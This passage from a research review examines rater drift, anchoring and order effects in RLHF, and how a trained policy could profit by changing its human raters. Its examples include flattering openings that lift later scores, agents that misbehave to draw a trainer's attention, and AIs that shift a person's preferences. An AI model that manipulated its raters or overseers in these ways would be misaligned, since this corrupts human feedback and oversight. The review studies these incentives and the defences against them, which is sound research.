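The harm a shift does also depends on the question developers ask. A lenient mood that adds the same amount, s, to every answer's score drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r_A + s) − (r_B + s)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B).

If Uto's Marker 4 had compared essays in pairs, the changes in severity would not have affected which essay won. So the most detailed evidence on drift, which comes from exam marking, is mainly about changes in severity that would not affect pairwise comparisons.

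A growing taste for one feature doesn't cancel. Let f_A and f_B be the amount of warmth in each answer and w the weight a rater gives to warmth. Now

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B + w(f_A − f_B)),

and w drops out only if the two answers are equally warm. Suppose B is the better answer, with a score of 2 against 1 for A, but only A is warm (f_A = 1 and f_B = 0).

| Weight on warmth, w | Chance that the rater picks A |
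|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 73% |

The stronger taste for cautious drives that Dandekar and colleagues found in their driving experiment was a change of this sort.

Fatigue can have a different effect, making raters worse at telling answers apart. One way to model this is to multiply the quality difference by a number k between 0 and 1:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k(r_A − r_B)).

With scores of 2 and 1, a fully attentive rater (k = 1) picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a tired one (k = 0.5) picks it 62% of the time. The reward model would still learn the right order, but with a smaller gap between the two answers. If tiredness doesn't also weaken the rater's taste for warmth, though, warmth will count for relatively more. In the warmth example, with a weight of 0.5 on warmth, the attentive rater picks the worse answer 38% of the time and the tired one picks it 50%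 of the time.

Even for a general change in leniency, the cancellation assumes that s stays the same while the rater reads both answers. This may not hold if the rater uses the first answer as an anchor for judging the second.

Rating scales have no such protection. A developer could subtract each rater's average mark for the day, but that would also remove any real improvement in the answers from one day to the next.

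### What repeated items and calibration checks detect

Developers can measure some of this drift cheaply by having annotators rate some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

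They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone clicking at random but not much more. A rater who truly agrees with their own earlier choices 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on 20 repeats. Pooling 20 repeats from each of 100 raters gives 2,000, which is enough to detect a fairly small shift in the whole group.

To find drift, a developer should look at which way raters' judgements change as well as how often. Suppose raters change their minds on 400 of 2,000 repeated comparisons, so they agree with their earlier choices 80% of the time. If 200 changes favour the warmer answer and 200 favour the other answer, the raters are probably just inconsistent. If 260 favour the warmer answer and 140 favour the other, their taste has moved.

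A calibration check uses items whose correct verdict experts have agreed on in advance. It can reveal a bias that raters had from the start, which repeated items miss because they only compare raters' judgements with their earlier ones. It can also show whether a rater who changed moved closer to the guidelines or further from them.

Both methods can miss problems. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check while measuring the wrong thing. Also, check items can detect a shift in raters' tastes only if they contain the feature raters now favour. Raters who have come to prefer warm answers, for example, may still do well on calibration items about arithmetic.

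Neither method can identify the cause of a change. To find it, a developer could randomly assign some raters to an older policy and others to the newest one for a few weeks, then give both groups the same set of comparisons. Fatigue and practice should affect both groups about equally, so a reliable difference between them would have to come from the outputs they saw. A company that already collects ratings on several versions of a model could do this for little more than the cost of the repeats.

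## Anchoring and order effects in ratings

Drift builds up over hours or days, but a judgement can also depend on what the rater saw just before. In anchoring, an earlier number or item pulls a later judgement towards it. In a classic 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African. People typically guessed 25% if the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% if it had stopped at 65.

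An earlier item can also shift a later judgement away from it, which psychologists call contrast. In an example from the psychologist Allen Parducci, people thought poisoning a neighbour's barking dog was more evil after judging the theft of a hotel towel than after judging the use of guns on striking workers.

A policy gains by starting with a good answer if that answer raises the rating of the next one, but by starting with a bad answer if raters contrast each answer with the last.

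### Anchors before and after the facts

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested whether an anchor affects people's estimates more when they see it before the relevant information. They recruited 312 people online and analysed responses from the 289 who passed the attention checks. Each person estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Nile, after seeing background information and an anchor, a number that was clearly too high or too low. One group saw the anchor first and the other saw the background information first.

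The anchoring index measures how far people moved away from the number:

index = |estimate − anchor| / |true value − anchor|

An index of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, so lower values mean stronger anchoring. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. With a true value of 100 and an anchor of 200, those averages correspond to estimates of 149 and 132.

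Wu and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.52, but their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79. The effect may therefore be larger than they report, unless one of those means or standard deviations is wrong.

In a second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering either a two-digit or a six-digit number. Putting the anchor first had a larger effect when they were remembering six digits. The effect was also larger for people with a small working memory (d = 0.61 in the lowest third) than for people with a large one (d = 0.24 in the highest third). Raters who compare two long answers against a set of guidelines also have a lot to remember.

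The experiments used general-knowledge questions, so they don't show how strongly an anchor affects ratings of AI outputs. The closest parallel in AI outputs is an answer that confidently states a figure before giving the evidence.

### Pull and contrast in runs of judgements

Exam marking provides some of the best evidence that earlier ratings pull later ones towards them. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analysed 146,727 scores that 88 markers gave to essays in a Chinese university entrance exam. A computer distributed the essays at random, so a good essay was no more likely to follow a good one than a bad one. Yet if four of a marker's last nine scores were high instead of one, the next score was on average 0.59 points higher on a 20-point scale, or 13% of a standard deviation.

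The influence of one score on the next varied widely between markers. It was weaker in more experienced markers, and seven of the 88 showed no reliable effect. Some of the apparent influence could be drift, because a marker who is lenient for an hour will give several high scores in a row even if none of them affects the next.

Online reviewers seem to show contrast. In *Decision contamination in the wild*, Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019) studied 2.2 million Yelp reviews and more than four million Amazon reviews of films and television. For each extra star in a reviewer's last rating, the next rating was about 0.16 stars lower relative to that reviewer's average. The effect faded over about seven reviews, and the last rating explained only 2–3% of the variation in the next.

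The effect could have other causes. Vinson and colleagues point out that someone who has just had a terrible meal may choose the next restaurant more carefully. Part of the effect could also be arithmetic, because they compared each rating with an average that includes the previous rating. Yelp reviewers had written about four reviews each. For someone with four reviews, an extra star on the previous one raises the average of the three other than the current one by a third of a star, which makes the current rating look a third of a star lower. The effect disappeared when Vinson and colleagues shuffled the reviews, but shuffling within each person's reviews shouldn't remove this arithmetic, so it is unclear how much the check rules out.

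Studies of judged sport disagree about whether one competitor's score affects the next. A study of gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics found that scores were pulled toward the previous gymnast's score, with a partial correlation of 0.31 between the two. But the order wasn't random, so gymnasts of similar ability may have competed one after another. *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics* (Joustra, Koning and Krumer, 2021) used only finals in which officials had drawn lots for the order, with 1,434 routines from 2009 to 2017. It found no detectable effect of the previous gymnast's score (−0.013 standard deviations per standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.028).

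They did find that women scored 0.044 standard deviations higher for each later place in the order, which adds up to about 0.3 between the first and last of eight. Men showed no such trend. The judges may have become more generous, or the women may have performed better once they knew what score they had to beat.

Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, found contrast in six of eight Olympic events, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.36, and no effect in the other two. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each round had only eight dives. If one dive scores above the round's average, the other seven must average below it, which alone produces a correlation of about −0.13. The pairs also dived in the same order in every round, so if the draw put a strong pair just ahead of a weak one, the same pattern would recur in each round and in every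 judge's scores.

Kramer suggests that people rate a performance closer to the previous one when the two seem alike (pull) and further from it when they seem different (contrast). That would fit the results for the essays, which were all on the same topic, and the restaurants, which presumably varied a lot. The same rater might then show pull in a batch of similar answers and contrast in a mixed one. A policy couldn't rely on either effect without information about the other answers in the batch.

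### Position in preference data

When raters compare two answers, the first can act as an anchor for the second. In the dataset published with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The rest were ties after averaging across annotators.

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the second response scored higher more often, by a similar margin (39.3% to 33.9%). If the second responses were better, that would explain both gaps, but reading order could also have affected the separate scores.

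More recent evidence suggests that order can matter much more in a difficult task. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges of debates picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (n = 369).

Raters can also favour one position because it is easier to choose. Copilot Arena shows programmers two code completions, one above the other. They press tab to accept the top one and shift+tab to accept the bottom one. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses only the votes for the bottom completion, because some users may accept the top one without looking properly at the other.

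Developers can deal with most of this by randomising the order of the answers, as *Copilot Arena* (2025) does. Suppose the whole gap in HelpSteer2-Preference came from position. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer one point better would win about 76% of the time in the favoured position and 70% in the other. In random order it would win about 73% of the time, the same as with no position effect. Randomising stops careless votes from consistently helping one model, although those votes remain uninformative.

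### AI judges and earlier scores

AI models now supply many ratings, and they show order effects too. When the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared pairs of responses in both orders, they chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Wu and colleagues prove that removing order effects exactly from this type of model by averaging over every possible order takes a number of runs that grows factorially with the number of items, although two answers need only two runs.

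Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affects an AI judge's grading. Eight models, all older than the current generation, graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also said that the text was a revision, gave an attempt number and listed a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

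Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. The average change ranged from almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B to −0.41 for GPT-4.1 and −0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. These results concern AI graders, so they don't measure how much an earlier score would influence a human rater.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the earlier score itself, because the prompt added other details and the researchers tried only low scores. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. But on a summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about a quarter of a point.

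Warning GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score removed its effect in one test but not in another. On the summary, the model's scores still fell by about as much as without the warning. On a company's message-screening data, seeing a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label. The simplest protection is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need them.

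### What a policy controls

A policy can order an answer so that a confident conclusion comes before the evidence, or praise before criticism. *The role of review structure in perceived helpfulness* reports that the order of positive and negative remarks in Amazon reviews is related to how many readers find them helpful. The most helpful reviews of highly rated products became more positive as they went on, while those of poorly rated products began positively. These are correlations, but RLHF could reward a policy for arranging its answers in the order raters prefer.

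A policy that arranged a single response to benefit from order effects would be exploiting a fixed bias, since a new rater would respond to the arrangement in the same way. In a conversation, the policy also writes the earlier turns, so its first reply can set an expectation that affects how the user judges its fifth. This could be exploiting rater learning, if training credits the first reply for the later rating.

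A policy has much less control over a shuffled queue of separate items, because it has no information about which answer the rater will see next or whether another model wrote it. Suppose raters show contrast, scoring an answer higher when it follows a poor one, and the queue contains equal numbers of answers from two models. A deliberately poor answer from one model would help the other model's next answer as often as its own, but only the first model would receive the low rating.

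### When holding back pays

Even a policy that wrote every answer in the queue might not gain from contrast. Suppose a rater judges each answer against a running average of past quality:

rating = quality − k × (running average)

Here k measures how much a good record raises the rater's standards. The average follows the same update rule as the expectation V in the gambling tasks, with a learning rate of α.

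If the policy makes its first answer one point worse, it immediately loses one point. The running average is then lower by α for the second answer, by α(1 − α) for the third, and so on. The later ratings therefore rise by a total of

kα + kα(1 − α) + kα(1 − α)² + … = k.

The net change is k − 1, so holding back lowers the long-run total whenever k is below 1. With α = 0.3 and k = 0.5, for example, the next three ratings rise by 0.15, 0.11 and 0.07. The policy never recovers more than half of the point it gave up. The table shows the net change for α = 0.3.

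| k | After 3 more ratings | After 10 more ratings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.67 | −0.51 | −0.50 |
| 1.0 | −0.34 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.01 | +0.46 | +0.50 |

A value of k above 1 would be strange. If quality stays at q, the rating settles at (1 − k)q, so a rater with k above 1 would eventually rate a consistently excellent assistant below a consistently mediocre one. In the review data, the effects of the last seven ratings also add up to less than 1, about 0.45 for Yelp and 0.35 for Amazon. These sums are only a rough guide to k, because Vinson and colleagues estimated each effect separately and used past ratings instead of past quality. If arithmetic inflated those effects, the true value would be lower still.

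The calculation assumes that old answers fade from the average. If a rater gave equal weight to everything they had seen, a first answer that was one point worse would raise later ratings by a total of k(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). At k = 0.5, this would more than make up for the weak first answer after four more answers. A weak start could then raise the policy's total rating even with k below 1, so a policy would need to learn how long its raters remember as well as how strongly they contrast.

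Pairwise comparison removes the incentive in this model, because the rater subtracts the same amount from both answers.

If raters show pull instead, k is negative, and a policy that withholds a point from an early answer loses more than that point. At k = −0.5, it eventually loses 1.5 points for each point withheld. A policy that could produce only a limited number of excellent answers would do best to give them early, much as RaCaS did with the target's rewards.

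## Human trainers who change their feedback as the agent improves

Years before companies used RLHF on language models, researchers had people train game-playing programs and robots in real time. One person watched one agent and pressed buttons to reward or punish what it had just done. The trainer saw only that agent's behaviour, so the agent influenced nearly everything the trainer could use to judge it.

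### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. In Tetris, a person watches each piece land and presses one key for a good placement or another for a bad one. The agent then moves its prediction part of the way towards the actual feedback, much as a player updates V in the gambling tasks.

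Nine people trained Tetris agents this way. Their agents cleared about 66 lines on average in the third game, while one earlier method had needed 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually did far better, but took many more games.

TAMER counts only the feedback on what the agent has just done. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers the long-term effects of a move, so the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback. Without future feedback, the agent can't learn that a move now will make the trainer more generous a minute later, so TAMER doesn't meet the third condition for exploiting rater learning, credit for earlier outputs.

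Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make their feedback a "moving target", but they didn't test this.

### The same step, praised or punished

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent behaved earlier. The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a long detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. Each person saw one of these behaviours in the first two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how the three groups rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

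| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the other two. The researchers scripted every step, so no dog was learning to influence its trainer. They also told people in advance how good their dog was, which may have contributed to the effect.

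MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage function:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent usually does

Suppose crossing the green is worth 1, the detour 2 and the shortest path 3. The detour then has an advantage of +1 for a dog that always crosses the green, −1 for a dog that always takes the shortest path, and 0 for a dog that always takes the detour. Yet people gave the dog that always took the detour the lowest average feedback, probably because they judged it by a fixed standard as well as by its own record.

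MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely. With TAMER, praise can make an action less likely. Suppose a TAMER robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The trainer, by now used to good behaviour, gives it only 1 for staying still. If the prediction for staying still moves halfway towards that, it falls to 2.5, so the robot moves forward next time. The researchers produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot.

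That robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but with TAMER it learned only the three that needed no multi-stage training. The trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suit COACH, so ordinary people might not see the same difference. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when feedback follows the advantage function, and proved that a modified version converges.

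COACH can also credit earlier actions. The robot acted every 33 milliseconds, and the credit an action got from ordinary feedback halved for about every half-second that had passed since the action. Credit from a special +4 reward faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier still got about 70% as much credit as the latest one. If something the robot did early in a session had made its trainer more generous, this reward would have strengthened that behavior.

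### Whether an agent can profit from rising standards

If a trainer rewards improvement by giving feedback equal to the quality of an action minus the trainer's expectation, an agent gains nothing in the long run by behaving badly on purpose and then collecting praise for recovering. This feedback rule is the contrast model with k = 1, where the feedback lost in a relapse equals the feedback gained in the recovery.

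The result changes if people praise improvement more than they punish decline. If a recovery added 2 points and a relapse subtracted 1, an agent could gain a point from every cycle of relapse and recovery for as long as the trainer kept watching.

Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* describes a simpler version of this problem, called "positive circuits". People tend to give more praise than punishment. If a task ends when the agent reaches its goal, an agent that adds up future praise may get more of it by going round in circles than by finishing. The agent can exploit this bias even if the trainer's generosity never changes.

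Knox and Stone (2014) reduced the problem by letting tasks continue after the agent reached the goal, and they trained agents successfully on long-run human reward. This training gives the agent the incentive that TAMER lacks. But an agent that plans with a model of the task that leaves out the trainer's state still couldn't work out how to make the trainer more generous.

### An agent that misbehaves when its trainer goes quiet

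In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) deliberately tried to influence students who were training TAMER agents to play Tetris.

Their first experiment tested whether people give less feedback when they know they are teaching, since a teacher might stop once the agent plays reasonably well. It compared 27 students who knew they were teaching with 30 who believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

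In the second experiment, some agents played worse when feedback became less frequent.

| Group | Students | How the agent chose its moves |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 | Always the move with the highest predicted feedback |
| Reactive | 30 | Worse moves when its own trainer gave less feedback |
| Yoked | 30 | Worse moves when a different student, from the reactive group, had given less feedback |

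The yoked group separates the effect of bad play in general from that of bad play that responds to the trainer. The reactive agents responded quickly because the measure of recent feedback gave the latest move about 80% of the weight. If a student had rated every move and then skipped one, the measure fell from 1 to 0.2. The agent was then more likely to choose a mediocre move, or even the one it ranked last.

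The frequency of feedback across all the students did not differ significantly between the groups. But the bad moves hurt learning. When the researchers later tested every agent on its best play, agents from the greedy group cleared more lines than those from the reactive group (p = 0.015) or the yoked group (p = 0.024).

Knox and colleagues then looked only at students whose agents had learned to play well, reasoning that a deliberately bad move hardly stands out if the agent usually plays badly. This left 16 students in the greedy group and 10 in each of the others. Among these students, the reactive group gave the most feedback, but the evidence that it gave more than the greedy group was weak (p < 0.1).

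Even that difference may come from the selection. Training an agent that keeps misbehaving probably takes persistence, so the students who managed it may have been people who give a lot of feedback anyway. The researchers say they established a causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, but their data don't support a conclusion that firm.

The researchers added the rule that made the agent play badly, while TAMER learned only which moves people liked. The rule was meant to get more feedback rather than higher ratings. A trainer who starts paying attention again to punish a bad move lowers the agent's score, so a policy trained on approval would benefit from playing badly only if the extra attention later led to enough praise to make up for the punishment.

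In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues investigated an agent that tries to get more and better feedback through behaviour that isn't part of the task.

### Robots that plan around a person's learning

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) built a robot that plans how to change what a person believes. People steered a robot arm with hand gestures and had to learn to correct for a sideways drift that the researchers had added in software. The researchers trained a neural network on the movements of 12 people learning without help, to predict how each experience would change a person's understanding of the arm. The robot used these predictions to plan its own movements, which it blended equally with the person's commands. Its reward penalised it for errors in the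 person's understanding and for changing their commands.

Ten other people used the arm both with and without this teaching, with the drift in a different direction each time. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, and people's commands were closer to ideal with the teaching than without it (p = 0.001). But they didn't report better control or a better understanding of the robot, perhaps because the sessions were short. If raters can also change without noticing, asking them whether a model has influenced them won't reliably detect the influence.

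The researchers had given that robot the goal of changing people, but they removed that goal in a simulation. A simulated person was steering an object towards one of three trays, unaware that only one had enough room. The robot earned reward for getting the object to the correct tray with little effort and without overriding the person much. None of the reward depended on what the person wanted.

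However, the robot's model included how the person's goal would change with experience. The robot intervened strongly at first, until the simulated person wanted the right tray too. After that, it had little to override. Another robot, which treated the person's goal as fixed, eventually stopped intervening and followed the person's commands.

In this simulation, the robot had an incentive to change the person, although nobody had asked it to. The incentive came from two features that standard RLHF lacks: the robot could predict how the person would change, and its reward counted later steps.

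In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) found that an agent can learn to influence people from recordings alone. They used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players make soup in a shared kitchen. Their method estimates how much reward each recorded move eventually leads to, which lets it combine parts of different recordings. For example, it could combine a recording in which a player puts a plate down by mistake with another in which a player picks up a plate that happens to be nearby.

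When soups delivered by the partner earned double, the agent learned to leave a plate beside the partner, a tactic nobody in the recordings had used. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. In a second set of kitchens, where soups made only from tomatoes earned double, the agent learned to block the way to the onions until its partner went for tomatoes.

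Ten people played with the agents, and their teams scored higher than teams with agents that imitated the recorded players. To find out why, the researchers paired the tomato-task agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents then scored about the same, which suggests that the gain with real people came from changes in how those people played.

It is less clear that the players learned anything, because someone who can't reach the onions may fetch tomatoes without changing their strategy. Hong and colleagues note that teams scored more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but a team that starts with an empty pot would probably do that even without learning.

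In this study, the agent discovered the tactics through training, and they worked on real people. However, the researchers chose to reward it for soups, not for its partner's approval. Unlike the adversary trained against a fitted network, this agent didn't need a simulated person to practise on. A model might therefore learn similar tactics from a company's conversation logs alone, if training rewarded later approval.

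### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

Influencing what a person learns can also help them. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a robot that assists someone who doesn't yet know their own preferences. In each round, the person asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one they get, and the person finds out how good it is. The robot sees the requests but not how much the person enjoyed the result.

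If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, the robot can choose whatever they have requested most often. This can fail if they are still learning. Suppose someone enjoys their first jazz record and dislikes their first folk record. They keep asking for jazz and the robot keeps playing it, so they may never discover that they would have preferred folk. Chan and colleagues prove that if a person always requests the option that has been best so far, this rule can leave them stuck with a worse one forever.

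They then trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds, with four options that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of their learning | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
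| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot did not account for the person's learning, four of the five learners did worse than they would have alone. The first learner gained the most from a robot with the right model because each of the learner's requests showed whether the last option had given a reward.

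In another version, the robot could choose an option itself or let the simulated person choose. It learned to give the person experience of all the options, watch what they picked, and then stick with the apparent favourite. A chatbot that shows a user several styles before settling on one would behave similarly.

Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people, and they trained the robots on those people's actual rewards. A developer with real users has only their requests and ratings, and might be unable to tell from these whether an assistant has helped people discover what they like or has made them easier to please.

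### One trainer or a large pool

An agent with one trainer can respond to that person. The reactive Tetris agent could play badly after a skipped rating because the same student would judge its next move. In a large pool of raters, the one who has stopped paying attention probably won't judge the next answer, and the policy usually has no information about who will.

Having many raters also delays the benefit of influencing one. Suppose an answer makes a rater more generous towards the next answer they see from the same policy. That is the policy's next answer if there is only one trainer, but it comes about 1,000 answers later on average if answers are assigned at random to 1,000 raters. Training would have to connect the two answers despite the unrelated ratings in between, and rotating raters between models would make this even harder.

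A policy trained by one person can also benefit from learning that person's quirks, whereas one trained on ratings from a pool of raters benefits mainly from tactics that work on many of them.

Someone who uses the same assistant every day is in some ways more like a TAMER trainer than like a paid annotator. Companies usually combine feedback from many users, so training may not teach the model one person's quirks. It could still teach the model to treat different kinds of people differently, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations would have more information about which kind it is talking to.

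## When training rewards a policy for changing its rater

Training rewards a policy for changing its rater only if later ratings count towards the reward for an earlier answer. Some training procedures that look safe allow this.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let h stand for the rater state. An answer earns a rating, r(answer, h), and then moves the rater to a new state:

h_next = f(h, answer)

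For a conversation with two answers, the total rating is

total = r(first answer, h) + r(second answer, f(h, first answer)).

The first answer appears in both terms because it affects its own rating directly and the second answer's rating indirectly, by changing the state in which the rater judges the second answer. In a longer conversation, the indirect effect extends to every later rating that the changed state influences.

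Suppose a policy can give a plain or a flattering first answer, followed by the same second answer either way. The ratings in this example are invented.

| First answer | Its own rating | Rating of the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Flattery loses 0.2 directly and gains 0.3 indirectly, so it comes out 0.1 ahead.

In standard single-answer training, a frozen reward model with no term for h scores each answer, and the answer gets credit only for that score. Training therefore favours the plain opening, which scores 0.8 against 0.6, and does not count the indirect effect.

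If the rater scores the conversation as a whole, both answers are reinforced according to the total, and training favours the flattering opening because its total is 1.6 rather than 1.5. The algorithm doesn't need access to the function f. It generates many conversations and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, including their opening lines. If totals typically vary by 0.5 for unrelated reasons, about 200 conversations of each kind, a small number for a training run, are enough to distinguish a difference of 0.1 from that variation.

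Now suppose a different rater judges the second answer. That rater hasn't seen the flattery and gives 0.7 whatever the opening was, so the plain opening wins by 1.5 to 1.3. If the same rater judges both answers with probability q, flattery's net advantage is

−0.2 + 0.3q,

which is positive only when q is above two-thirds. Rotating raters even some of the time is enough here, but it would have to be much more thorough if the effect lasted longer. If flattery raised the next five ratings by 0.3 each, it would pay whenever q was above about 0.13.

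Rotating raters between conversations removes the incentive to flatter them, but a flattered rater adds 0.3 to the rating of the next answer they see in another conversation. Ratings across the project still rise, but the extra reward goes to an answer that didn't cause the increase.

### Which version of the person should judge

The example treats a higher total as what the developer wants, even though the rater's standards changed on the way. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper examines whether any rule for adding up a person's judgements avoids this problem. Its model of an AI that can alter a person's cognitive state is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, and it has five parts:

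- the situations that can arise
- the cognitive states the person can be in
- the actions the AI can take
- a rule that gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, depending on the current ones and the AI's action
- a separate reward function for each cognitive state.

An ordinary decision process has a single reward function, so "maximise the reward" fully specifies the goal. When the rater can change, the developer also has to choose which version of the rater scores each step. If the AI can influence which version does the scoring, it may get a higher reward by changing the person.

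In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob hates them and scores them −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them +100. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table shows what the AI would do under each if Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracies.

| Objective | Who scores each step | What the AI does to Bob | Main weakness |
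|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Converts him, given at least three steps | Rewards changing the judge |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even in one step | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in his starting views |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop further |
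| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Allows tricks that pay at once |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developer picks | Depends on the version | Someone has to decide which Bob is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the AI no worse than having no AI | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

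Five of the eight leave Bob alone, but they fail in other cases. In another example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Scoring everything by his initial wishes seems to give an AI no reason to change them, but the AI would then push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

With real-time reward, an AI can gain by moving a rater into a state where they give everything higher scores. Suppose a person in their usual state gives 5 points when the AI leaves them alone and 0 when it influences them, while in the influenced state they give 25 and 20. In both states, they prefer to be left alone by 5 points. Over ten steps, though, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them every time earns 0 on the first step and 20 on each of the other nine, for a total of 180. Pairwise comparison would protect against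 this kind of influence, as it does against general leniency, because a rater who compared the two actions side by side would choose to be left alone in either state.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examined either encourages influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their examples are deliberately simple, with reward functions that the developer knows exactly. The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

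### How far ahead the training looks

The AI loses 100 points once by converting Bob and gains 100 on every later step. If doing nothing scores 0, the AI breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a world with two cognitive states, where a person can't leave the influenced state. If the best long-run average score is higher after influence than without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will always influence the person, provided it plans far enough ahead.

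A short horizon may discourage some kinds of influence, but not those that are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but later makes users distrust the site. A recommender optimized only for the next step will choose clickbait every time, while one optimized over a longer horizon can account for the lost trust and avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, longer horizons could also reward slower forms of influence, such as building an addictive habit.

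Ordinary RLHF is hard to place on this scale because its position depends on what counts as a step. It resembles myopic reward if a whole answer is one step, but final reward if each word is a step, since raters form an opinion as they read and give their verdict at the end. In the second case, training rewards a policy for persuading the rater over the course of a single answer, which is still exploiting a fixed bias.

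Carroll and colleagues also suggest that training on the sum of a user's reactions to every turn would resemble real-time reward, and training on one reaction at the end would resemble final reward. Both comparisons depend on strong assumptions, including that the conversation reveals the person's cognitive state. The policy's incentive also depends on who gives the rating. If a paid annotator scores a transcript of someone else's conversation, the incentive is to influence the annotator, and the user matters only as far as the annotator cares about them.

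### Short-sighted learners and the loop around them

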